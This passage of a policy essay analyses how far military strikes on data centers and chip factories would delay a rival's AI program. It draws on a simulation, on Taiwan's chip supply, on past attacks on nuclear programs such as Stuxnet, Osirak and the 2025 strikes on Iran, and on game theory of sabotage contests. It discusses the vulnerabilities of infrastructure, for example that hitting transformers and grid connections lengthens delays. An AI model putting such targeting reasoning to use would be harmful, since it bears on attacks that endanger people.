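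The simulation assumes that developers will keep putting most of their chips into a few enormous sites, but today's compute is more spread out. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold less than half of the world's total, so destroying 90 percent of American compute now would probably require hitting many more than several dozen sites, unless the ones outside the database are unusually large. Mazarr's count of targets was in the hundreds.

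China would have the harder task because it would need to destroy more sites than the United States would, an ocean away, with forces less able to operate at that distance. The simulation's author thinks an American attack would be very difficult and a Chinese one almost infeasible. Data centers that American companies build abroad could be easier to reach, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take more interest in them as the industry expands.

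### What if one developer gets all the remaining chips?

A country normally divides its compute among many companies, most of which are not training frontier models. After an attack, the government could take what was left and give it to the leading developer. In the simulation, that developer receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and 90 percent of all later additions, and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centers and factories.

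Rough figures for OpenAI show how that is possible. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.4 million. OpenAI uses about 1.7 million. If it spends 37 percent of that on serving customers, the simulation's starting figure, it has about 1.1 million left for research. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of American compute would leave the country with 1.4 million. If OpenAI received 90 percent of those, it would have 1.3 million for research, slightly more than before the attack.

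The developer would gain less later on from taking compute back from customers for research, because in the simulation the share serving customers falls to about 9 percent.

An attack on chip factories alone could even speed up the leading developer. If China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI and Washington responded by pooling the country's chips, OpenAI would receive 13 million H100-equivalents, almost eight times what it has. At recent growth rates, it would otherwise take about two years to reach that total.

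Pooling would be harder in practice, because the chips come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and code written for one type can run badly on another. The chips would also still be in different buildings, under different owners. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* adds that much of what makes a lab productive is tacit knowledge, which a government cannot simply order people to hand over. The essay starts from a dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. It remains unclear how the law would have applied. Still, a government whose data centers were under attack would probably meet less resistance than one arguing over a contract, and it could leave the lab's staff in place and only redirect chips to them.

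A defender can also pool its chips only once. The simulation's author expects that the fears leading one country to attack would also lead the other to centralize its AI program. If the defender had given most of its chips to one developer before the attack, it would have few left to pool, and the delay would be close to the full figure.

### Could a country bury or scatter its compute?

A 1.1-gigawatt data center such as New Carlisle gives off about that much heat, so even if its chips were deep underground, it would need large cooling equipment and power lines on the surface, where an attacker could hit them. Smaller sites are easier to protect. The Lefdal Mine data center in Norway operates in a former mine and cools its computers with water from a fjord. But moving a large share of a country's chips underground would take years, so it is more likely to help against a second attack than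 the first.

Scattering the chips may be more practical. If a training run that needed 160,000 H100s were split evenly across 20 sites, each site would have 8,000 chips. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to chips, each would draw about 13 megawatts. Many ordinary commercial data centers are that large or larger, so an attacker would have to work out which ones belonged to the project.

Communication between the sites is the main technical difficulty. In ordinary training, each step takes a few seconds, and the chips exchange updates after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is two terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds to send that, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

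In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then the sites combine their updates and continue from the result. If a site took 500 steps of ten seconds each between exchanges, sending the updates would add only about 3 percent to the training time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

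Training a model across distant sites works, at least on a modest scale. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly one eight-thousandth as many as Grok 4's. Large companies have preferred a few big sites with fast private links. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training run. Going from two giant sites to dozens of small ones would be a big step, and a defender would also need to protect the cables between them.

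Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better methods, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing beyond today's frontier. They conclude that sabotage can slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. They also warn that if a country has begun to hide its work, an attacker may fire missiles at a data center that has nothing to do with frontier AI.

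Forethought suggests that, under an agreed slowdown, legitimate projects could favor methods that work well only at large scale or on special hardware, so that a small secret project would gain little by stealing them. An attacker cannot steer a defender toward such methods, and each attack would give the defender another reason to look for methods that work on scattered chips.

### What if Taiwan's chip factories were destroyed?

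Taiwan's chip factories are the closest thing the AI industry has to a single point of failure. Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* reports that TSMC makes nearly all the compute the United States demands, and until recent years made China's too. Data centers are spread across many countries, but a few plants in Taiwan make most of their chips.

TSMC's factory in Arizona gives some idea of how long rebuilding would take. The company announced it in May 2020 and began large-scale production in late 2024, more than four years later, in peacetime and with experienced engineers from Taiwan and working suppliers. A government in an emergency could speed up permits and construction, but could not easily get machines faster. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and has lately shipped fewer than 50 a year. If an attack destroyed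 150 of them, ASML would need over three years to replace them at that rate, even if it sold to nobody else.

The United States would still have some chips and some capacity to make more. TSMC's Arizona factory made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, although at the time the chips still depended on Taiwan for advanced packaging. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but moving a chip design to another manufacturer usually takes a year or more. All the chips already in data centers would keep running.

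For that reason, destroying the factories would help China less than it might seem, and would at first preserve the American lead. At its 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need about 14 years to close the gap between China's roughly 2 million and America's 14.4 million. If it doubled its output every year, it would need about four, but it has had trouble finding enough memory for the chips it makes now. China would also lose the Nvidia chips it buys, smuggles or rents, since those come from Taiwan too.

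The rest of the economy would also suffer, because phones, cars and factory equipment all over the world use TSMC's chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. China might also prefer the factories intact. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a settlement that gives China access to the technology of TSMC or ASML, which would be worth much more to Beijing than destroyed factories.

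The United States, by contrast, could bomb the factories of SMIC, Huawei's main chip manufacturer, and stop TSMC's chips from reaching China without damaging its own supply. This would cut off most of China's new compute, but it would mean attacking the mainland of a nuclear power.

### What would make the delay longer or shorter?

The simulation assumes that the defender spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. Its author concedes that private investors and insurers might not want to fund or insure buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy. The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf did make insurers reluctant. If the government didn't make up the shortfall, the delay would be longer than the simulation suggests.

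Data center construction faces local opposition even in peacetime. *Nearly $200 Billion Worth of Data Center Projects Have Been Blocked* (Gil, 2026) reports that such opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at least 45 more, worth nearly $68 billion, in the second. An emergency might override this opposition or strengthen it, since few people would want to live near a target.

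Electricity could be a bigger obstacle. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the time it takes to get power affects a data center's returns more than energy prices or taxes do, and a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million during its life. If an attack spared the grid connections, the owners could rebuild on the same sites without waiting for new connections, so an attacker would do more damage by destroying the transformers too. Suppose a program lost 90 percent of its chips a year before its milestone and had nowhere to install new ones for 12 months. In the simple calculation, its delay would grow from four months to seven, even if all the chips that arrived in the meantime went into service on the first day of the second year.

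The simulation also leaves people out. An attack that killed engineers, or frightened them into leaving, would slow research in a way that new chips couldn't fix. A wider war could draw workers, money and electricity away from AI, and the two sides might attack much more than compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that assassinations and secret government projects would probably follow if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, and that enough mutual sabotage could delay AI.

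The most uncertain assumption is how fast methods improve. The finding that no late attack delays the defender by more than three years depends on an intelligence explosion, which would soon leave the defender needing far fewer chips. If methods improved slowly, or if useful experiments needed ever more compute, as Chan and colleagues think possible, the defender would have to wait for new chips and the delay would be longer.

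The defender could also shorten the delay by stealing a rival's newest model or by keeping some chips in storage, away from known sites. Allies afraid of being attacked next might give it a good deal of help.

### Would the rival be out of the contest?

Even the largest attack in the simulation does not stop a country permanently. It can destroy 90 percent of the country's compute, but the country rebuilds unless the attacker keeps bombing, and a state determined to continue eventually reaches superintelligence. The simulation's author therefore thinks it would be a mistake to rely on strikes for a lasting stalemate.

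A delay of one to three years could still decide a race with a finish line. It is well above the six-month threshold set by Delaney, who mentored the simulation's author, and longer than the gap of some months between the best American and Chinese models. If the United States delayed China by two years and finished within that time, China would effectively be out of the race, while a two-year delay to the United States could let China finish first.

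But the attack only helps if the attacker's own program survives intact. If the victim destroyed 90 percent of the attacker's compute in return, both countries would slow down by about the same factor, and whichever had been ahead would probably still be ahead. According to the simulation's author, an American counterstrike would leave China even further behind than when it started.

Waiting for the victim to give up is unlikely to work either. An attack would confirm the victim's worst fears about its rival, and the victim would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control and focus on abilities that could defeat the next attack. The attacker might gain two years, but throughout them it would face a nuclear-armed opponent with little interest in negotiating and a strong reason to build superintelligence as fast as it could.

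## What did sabotage, killings and bombing do to nuclear programs?

No country has tried to destroy most of a great power's computing capacity, but states have been attacking one another's nuclear programs since 1942. Nuclear programs depend, as AI does, on scarce machines, specialized materials and a limited number of experts, so these attacks provide a long record of how such a technology recovers. Iran is the main case because its enemies have tried nearly every method, including supply controls, malware, assassinations and bombs.

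Iran's program has mostly consisted of enriching uranium, which means raising its share of U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent U-235, while power reactors typically need 3 to 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. To build a bomb, Iran would also have to turn the uranium into metal and make a device that sets it off, a stage called weaponization. Iran denies wanting nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, think it stopped working on a warhead in 2003, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

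### Did supply controls hold Iran back?

Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment program, but it did not announce its first enriched uranium until 2006. During those years the United States pressed China, Russia and other suppliers not to sell Iran nuclear equipment, and in December 2006 the UN Security Council banned such sales worldwide. These controls, poor management and a pause of more than two years that Iran accepted during talks with European governments probably each account for part of the 19-year gap, but there is no agreed estimate of how much each contributed.

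The controls seem to have limited the quality of Iran's centrifuges more than their number. Better models need carbon fiber or very strong steel, which Iran had trouble buying, so for years it relied on the IR-1, a copy of an old European design. It smuggled in some parts and learned to make others, as China has done with chips. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

### How much damage did Stuxnet do?

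Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It ran the machines too fast, slowed them almost to a stop weeks later, and showed the operators normal readings throughout. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Around the end of 2009, Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges it had installed at Natanz, and Stuxnet is the most likely reason.

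Estimates of the delay differ widely. In 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years, and that some experts doubted that figure. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the buildup of enriched uranium. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses.

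Public figures suggest a short delay. By August 2010 Iran had about as many centrifuges at Natanz as before the attack, and it was producing more enriched uranium each month. The number of centrifuges grew from about 3,000 in late 2007 to 19,000 six years later, doubling about every 27 months. By the recovery formula for chips, a program growing at that rate would replace a loss of 1,000 centrifuges out of 8,700 in about four months. But IAEA counts do not show how many more centrifuges Iran would have installed without Stuxnet. The administration's estimate could be closer to the truth if the attack also made Iran postpone a large expansion.

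### Did killing scientists slow the program?

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists linked to the nuclear program and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, but the number of centrifuges kept rising. Iran put Abbasi in charge of its atomic energy organization less than three months after the attack on him.

The next killing may have sped up the program. In November 2020 gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the earlier warhead effort, in an attack that most observers attribute to Israel. Within days Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent, up from less than 5 percent. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that production might take nine months to recover. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent, and it began that week. Sabotage had broken many of its centrifuges,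 yet Iran ended up closer to having material for a bomb. The attacks gave Iran an occasion to escalate, but it also had other reasons, since the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and Iran wanted leverage in new talks.

The killings in June 2025 were on a much larger scale. During a 12-day war, Israel killed 19 senior nuclear scientists, according to a study by the Institute for Science and International Security that the conservative Washington Free Beacon covered in *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*. Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 attack, also died in the war.

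David Albright, a former UN inspector who runs the institute, says that knowledge can't be bombed "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Drawings and test results survive in archives, but much of the skill needed to make a device work the first time exists only in people. This fits Waldinger's finding that German science took far longer to recover from losing people than from losing buildings. Albright says the effect is to make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, which is hard to express as a delay in months.

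### How far did the bombing of June 2025 set Iran back?

Israel began bombing on June 13, 2025, but it had no weapons that could reach the deepest plants, as CSIS explains in *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. On June 22 the United States struck Natanz, Fordow, which lies inside a mountain, and the uranium complex at Isfahan. The attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Officials disagreed at once about what this had achieved:

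| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | June 2025 | Delay of a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Some enrichment could resume within months |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Delay of many years |
| The Pentagon | July 2025 | Delay of one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | By May 2026 | Nine to 12 months needed to build a bomb, up from three to six |

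Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure the time to different outcomes. American analysts usually estimate how long Iran would need to build a deliverable weapon, while Israeli analysts have a crude device in mind, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. Restarting a few centrifuges would take less time than either, and rebuilding the whole industry would take much longer. In *Post-Attack Assessment of Israeli and U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities*, Albright expected Iran to need a long time to approach its old capability. That is compatible with the nine to 12 months in the last row, because Iran could make one bomb without rebuilding its industry.

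The last row implies that the bombing added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Six months is also Delaney's threshold for effective sabotage of an AI project. But the estimate counts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so if Iran neither makes that decision nor rebuilds, it can remain nine to 12 months away for years.

### Why did losing 22,000 centrifuges add only about six months?

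Before the war Iran had already done most of the work of enrichment, and the results probably survived. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For F kilograms of feed, P of product and W of waste, with U-235 shares f, p and w, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Iran needs about 193 separative work units to make a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium if it leaves 0.3 percent U-235 in the waste. It needs only 2.2 units if it starts from 60 percent enriched uranium, even if it leaves 20 percent U-235 in the waste. About 99 percent of the work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent.

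A bomb that needs 25 kilograms would use 44 kilograms of the stockpile and take 56 more units of enrichment work. One of Iran's better centrifuges does about five units a year, so 100 of them could do that work in about six weeks. The whole stockpile would make ten bombs, which matches the IAEA's estimate. Most of the remaining nine to 12 months would presumably go into restoring equipment, making the metal and building the device.

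The stockpile is also easy to move. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are buried at Isfahan and perhaps 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stockpile through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

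### Did the second round of strikes do more?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. After two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb was still nine to 12 months. The American strikes had mostly hit conventional forces and Iran's leadership, though Israel also bombed some nuclear sites. Some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the program, thinks Iran's uranium is probably too deep for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to seize it.

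The Institute for Science and International Security was more optimistic about the second round of strikes. Its May analysis, described in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), concluded that they had badly disrupted weaponization. The Jerusalem Post reports that the targets included Min Zadai, a site the institute suspects of helping Iran recover its weapons capability after June 2025. If the suspicion is right, Iran had begun to rebuild within months, and the attackers had to return to stop it. The strikes also weakened Iran's air defenses, which would make work on a bomb easier to interrupt, though it would not slow that work.

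In November 2026 the IAEA still could not measure the damage from the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites, and the agency did not know the location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on the day the bombing began. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely on satellite images and spies to estimate how long the bombing delayed Iran's program.

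Iran's intentions are just as uncertain. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had publicly declared nuclear weapons forbidden, died in the war, and his son succeeded him. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing. American intelligence analysts doubted that more strikes would soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

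Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. The Obama administration estimated that this raised the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. The bombing had an effect of roughly the same size, although the two estimates measure different things. The deal also gave inspectors access, which they lost because of the bombing. Neither the deal nor the bombing set the program back permanently, and Iran expanded it again after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

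### Why did Iraq's program grow and Syria's end?

In 1979, saboteurs in France wrecked two reactor cores just before they were due to leave for Iraq, which delayed Iraq's Osirak project by six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Israel destroyed the French-built reactor in June 1981, fearing that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues that the reactor's design was poorly suited to this, and that even if Iraq had evaded the inspectors and French technicians, making enough plutonium for one bomb might have taken until well into the 1990s (summarized in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran*, 2012).

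After the raid, Iraq secretly expanded its program from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, by Reiter's figures. It turned to enriching uranium with powerful magnets, an inefficient method that the United States had used in the 1940s and described in public documents. Work on it began in 1982, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. The Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri recalled in an account published by Ynet that he and his colleagues had only been "dabbling" before the attack.

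*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Nobody knows whether Saddam Hussein would have ordered a weapons program without the raid. But even if the raid delayed Iraq, the reactor had posed little immediate danger, and Iraq used the time to build a more dangerous program.

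The Gulf War of 1991 interrupted Iraq's nuclear program, but inspectors did much of the dismantling. Bombers missed many sites because the United States and its allies did not know about them. In 1993 the CIA thought Iraq still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians and could produce enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if sanctions and inspections ended. Iraq had not restarted the program when the United States invaded in 2003, but this lasting setback required a military defeat followed by years of inspections and sanctions.

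Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed at al-Kibar in September 2007. According to American officials, North Korea had helped to build it, so Syria could not easily replace it alone. Syria denied that it was a reactor and cleared the site. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, considers a Syrian revival unlikely to succeed because weak states run by personal dictators tend to lack the institutions to manage a nuclear program. Syria also fell into civil war in 2011, which makes it hard to say how much of the lasting effect came from the bombing.

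### What made the damage last?

The broadest comparison, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), covers 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays and that wartime attacks delayed programs less, because they often missed important targets or failed for operational reasons. Attacks worked best when they came long before the target country was close to a bomb, but these early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law.

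The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very few cases. A later article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), counts only two since 1941, those on Iraq and Syria. Each country had concentrated its facilities in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's program again after the Osirak raid. In wartime, even a successful raid could have a small effect. According to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann), the Germans lost a few months' production because of a 1943 attack in Norway.

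In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A country just starting out may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find suppliers. A country partway to mastering the technology may or may not rebuild, since rebuilding costs more but the attack gives it a reason to want a deterrent. A country that can already do everything itself can rebuild fastest and may decide to build the bomb it had been putting off. The prediction for countries just starting out is not reliable, because Iraq's program was immature in 1981 and still grew after the attack. Iraq had oil money and a leader determined to spend it.

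Braut-Hegghammer, Fuhrmann and Kreps were all skeptical that bombing Iran would work. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly because it had the people to do so, and they rightly warned that it might have undisclosed sites that attackers could not find. But five months after the June 2025 war, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found little significant activity at the three main sites, apart from some clean-up and fortification. More than a year later, Iran was not known to have built a bomb.

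The most likely reason is that Iran expected the attackers to come back, and they did. Repeated attacks can suppress a program whose owner has the knowledge and money to rebuild. But they become less useful once the remaining targets are deep underground or in unknown locations, and they have to continue for as long as the owner wants the technology. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that this is a lasting solution, and points out that Iran, Iraq and Libya have each offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States.

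### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Enriched uranium stores the work of centrifuges in a form that is easy to move and hide, much as model weights store the results of a long training run. Destroying the centrifuges or computers leaves that work intact. Attacks may also push an AI project into secret sites, as they did Iraq's nuclear program, and make it harder for outsiders to see how much the attacks achieved.

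Even in its years of rapid expansion, though, Iran's stock of centrifuges took about three times as long to double as the world's AI compute does. At Iran's rate, a program that lost 90 percent of its machines would need 25 months to regain its old stock, compared with about eight at the rate of AI compute. Iran also had to rebuild under sanctions, with a far smaller economy than America's or China's.

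Uranium can't be copied the way model weights can, so a raid or an agreement that removed all of Iran's uranium cylinders would set its program back much further than the bombing did.

A long enough delay could also hurt an AI program more than a similar delay hurts a nuclear program, because rivals keep improving their AI. A country that builds its first nuclear weapon ten years late still has a weapon that can deter an invasion, but an AI program that reaches today's frontier ten years late would probably be far behind its rivals.

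The biggest difference between these cases and the AI rivalry may be that the United States and China already have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* that fear of military retaliation did not stop states from attacking nuclear programs. But the more than a dozen attacks on Fuhrmann's list were against countries without nuclear weapons, so the threat of retaliation was much smaller. Ukraine's strikes on data centers in Russia show that a nuclear arsenal does not always prevent such attacks, although Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, and decided against it.

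## How does a three-way contest change if shots only delay?

Most attacks on nuclear programs, and most attacks on AI programs so far, have set the target's program back without ending it. A truel (a three-way duel) in which shots only delay is a different game, because a player who is hit can still fire back and win.

### A race with setbacks

Suppose A, B and C are racing to a finish line. Each turn, all three act at the same time, and each either advances one step or fires at a rival. A shot hits with probability p, and a hit sends the target back d steps. The first to finish wins.

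A player who advances gains one step on both rivals, while a player who fires gains an average of p·d steps on the target and none on the bystander. If p is 1/2 and d is 3, a shot sets its target back 1.5 steps on average. The table shows the average change in each player's position in a turn when A and C both advance.

| Player | If B advances | If B fires at C |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | 0 |
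| C | +1 | −0.5 |

By firing at C, B gains half a step on C but loses a full step to A. A also gains one and a half steps on C just by carrying on, so it benefits more from the shot than B does.

In a race between two players, firing beats advancing if p·d is above 1. With three players, a player who cares equally about both rivals should fire only if p·d is above 2, because advancing gains ground on both at once. With n players, the threshold is n − 1. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad 2000) similarly concludes that sabotage in lobbying is a "small number" phenomenon, because harming one rival also helps all the others. The AI race has few players, so this effect may not restrain them much.

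### Who will fire at the leader?

Near the finish line, coming first matters more than the average gain. Suppose C needs three more turns and B needs four, and a player can fire only on the first turn. If B advances, C wins. If B fires, B will finish in five turns. The shot hits half the time and delays C to six turns, so B wins half the time. A one-step setback wouldn't help B even if it never missed, since C would still finish in four turns.

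Now suppose A also needs four turns. The table shows each player's chance of winning, with ties split evenly.

| | A advances | A fires at C |
|---|---|---|
| B advances | C wins | B 1/2, C 1/2 |
| B fires at C | A 1/2, C 1/2 | A 3/8, B 3/8, C 1/4 |

B can no longer gain by firing. If A advances, B loses whether or not it fires, and if A fires, B does better by advancing. A is in the same position, so each wants the other to fire, and C wins if neither fires. A and B could agree to fire together, which would give each a 3/8 chance of winning instead of none, but each would then be tempted to let the other fire alone.

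In the original truel, B has to shoot at C, because otherwise C will shoot B. In this race, B has much less reason to act, since the worst C will do is win. Similarly, a state that sabotages the leading AI power spends resources and risks retaliation, while every other competitor shares the benefit.

### Is the strongest player still the main target?

Very able contestants often still attract the most attacks when those attacks only set them back. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, compares this pattern with the truel, a three-way duel in which the best shooter draws the most fire for the same reason. Saboteurs typically damage a rival's performance without eliminating the rival, so models of sabotage are closer than the truel to most attacks on AI programs.

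Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, explains why the strongest rival is the best target. Overtaking one rival helps a player only if that player also beats everyone else. Suppose B has an 80 percent chance of finishing ahead of A and a 40 percent chance of finishing ahead of C. If these outcomes are independent, B wins 32 percent of the time. An attack that adds ten percentage points to B's chance against A raises this to 36 percent, while the same gain against C raises it to 40 percent.

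The strongest player in a truel is the most accurate shooter, but in a race it is the one most likely to finish first. A country with excellent hackers and a weak AI program would be a prime target in a truel but not in a race, unless its rivals wanted to stop it from attacking them.

There are several exceptions:

- Some players are easier to hit. Münster finds that these "easy victims" suffer more sabotage and win less often.
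- In a 2003 model by the economist Kong-Pin Chen, abler contestants tend to attract more sabotage, but the favorite is not always the main target. The damage from one attack depends on how much sabotage the victim already suffers, and contestants differ in their skill at sabotage.
- Players may try to knock out a weak rival early. Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, find that this can happen in the first of two rounds.
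- Second place may be worth having. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that several prizes can shift attacks toward weaker contestants.

The last exception could matter for AI. If the United States and China each expected to remain one of two AI powers, they might have more reason to keep a third country out than to attack each other.

Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004), 90 students competed in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, players first decided whether to attack each rival by raising that rival's costs, then chose how much effort to buy. Each player's chance of winning was proportional to their effort. In some groups one player, the favorite, had lower costs than the two underdogs. Players attacked the favorite at 74 percent of their opportunities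 and the underdogs at 58 percent. In groups with two favorites, the favorites attacked each other 61 percent of the time and the underdog 55 percent.

The underdogs attacked less often when they faced two favorites, 50 percent of the time instead of 74 percent, perhaps because they had given up hope of winning. The experiment had only ten groups of each kind, and an attack cost almost nothing compared with the prize. It is therefore better evidence of whom people attack than of how often states would attack.

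### Does the weakest player still gain by holding fire?

The weakest player, A, still benefits when the others fight, but that benefit is less likely to make it the winner. In the original truel, A was strong because it was certain to reach a final duel against one opponent. A race with setbacks has no final duel. If B hits C, A still has to finish ahead of both of them, and the few steps C loses may not be enough for A to catch up.

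Amengual and Toral show how much the weakest player's advantage depends on what a hit does. They compare the random-order truel with a variant in which three people try to change one another's opinions. In the variant, a hit converts the target to the shooter's opinion, so nobody leaves the game.

| Accuracy | Chance of winning the truel | Chance that this player's opinion prevails |
|---|---|---|
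| 100% | 29.0% | 38.6% |
| 80% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 23.4% |

The weakest player goes from first place to last when a hit converts the target into the shooter's ally instead of eliminating it. This result cannot be applied directly to AI, because delaying a rival does not make it an ally. It does show that the weakest player's advantage can disappear when a hit no longer removes anyone.

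Sabotage in Münster's model is closer to a delay, since it destroys part of the victim's output. When the other contestants concentrate their attacks on the stronger of two rivals, they narrow the gap between the two but do not reverse it. In a truel, by contrast, the weakest player can be the most likely to win. In a special case of Münster's model, all contestants have the same chance of winning, however much their abilities differ.

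The students' results fit this pattern. The lone favorite won 43 percent of the rounds and each underdog won 28 percent, although the favorite suffered the most attacks. By the formula that Harbring and colleagues use, the favorite should win 47 percent of the time without sabotage. If both underdogs always attacked the favorite and nobody attacked them, all three would have equal chances.

Holding fire also sacrifices less in a race than in a truel, where a player who shoots into the air wastes a turn. A player in a race can use that turn to advance, which makes restraint attractive to everyone, including the strongest player.

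But a weak player that catches up becomes a target itself. In Gürtler and Münster's two-round model, the leader suffers the most sabotage in the final round if its rivals can still catch it. Players who start level foresee this, so in the first round they neither work nor sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a later experiment with groups of three in which players who led before the last round suffered more attacks, and the prospect of this discouraged earlier work. In Münster's model, the most able contestants may decide not to compete, which is roughly the effect MAIM is supposed to have on a state considering a bid for superintelligence.

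### What changes when the target can shoot back?

In the race between B and C, C started three turns from the finish and B four. Suppose they can now fire on any turn. On the first turn, B fires and hits C while C advances, which leaves B four turns from the finish and C five. B now leads, but is one turn further from winning than C was at the start. C now has the same reason to fire that B had, so the race can continue indefinitely, unlike a truel, where each hit removes a player and brings the end closer.

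A third player that stays out of such an exchange gains on both of the others. Suppose B fires at C on the first turn, C fires at B on the second, and each player advances on any turn it doesn't fire. After two turns, B and C are each, on average, half a step behind where they started, while A has advanced two steps. B and C have therefore each lost two and a half steps relative to A.

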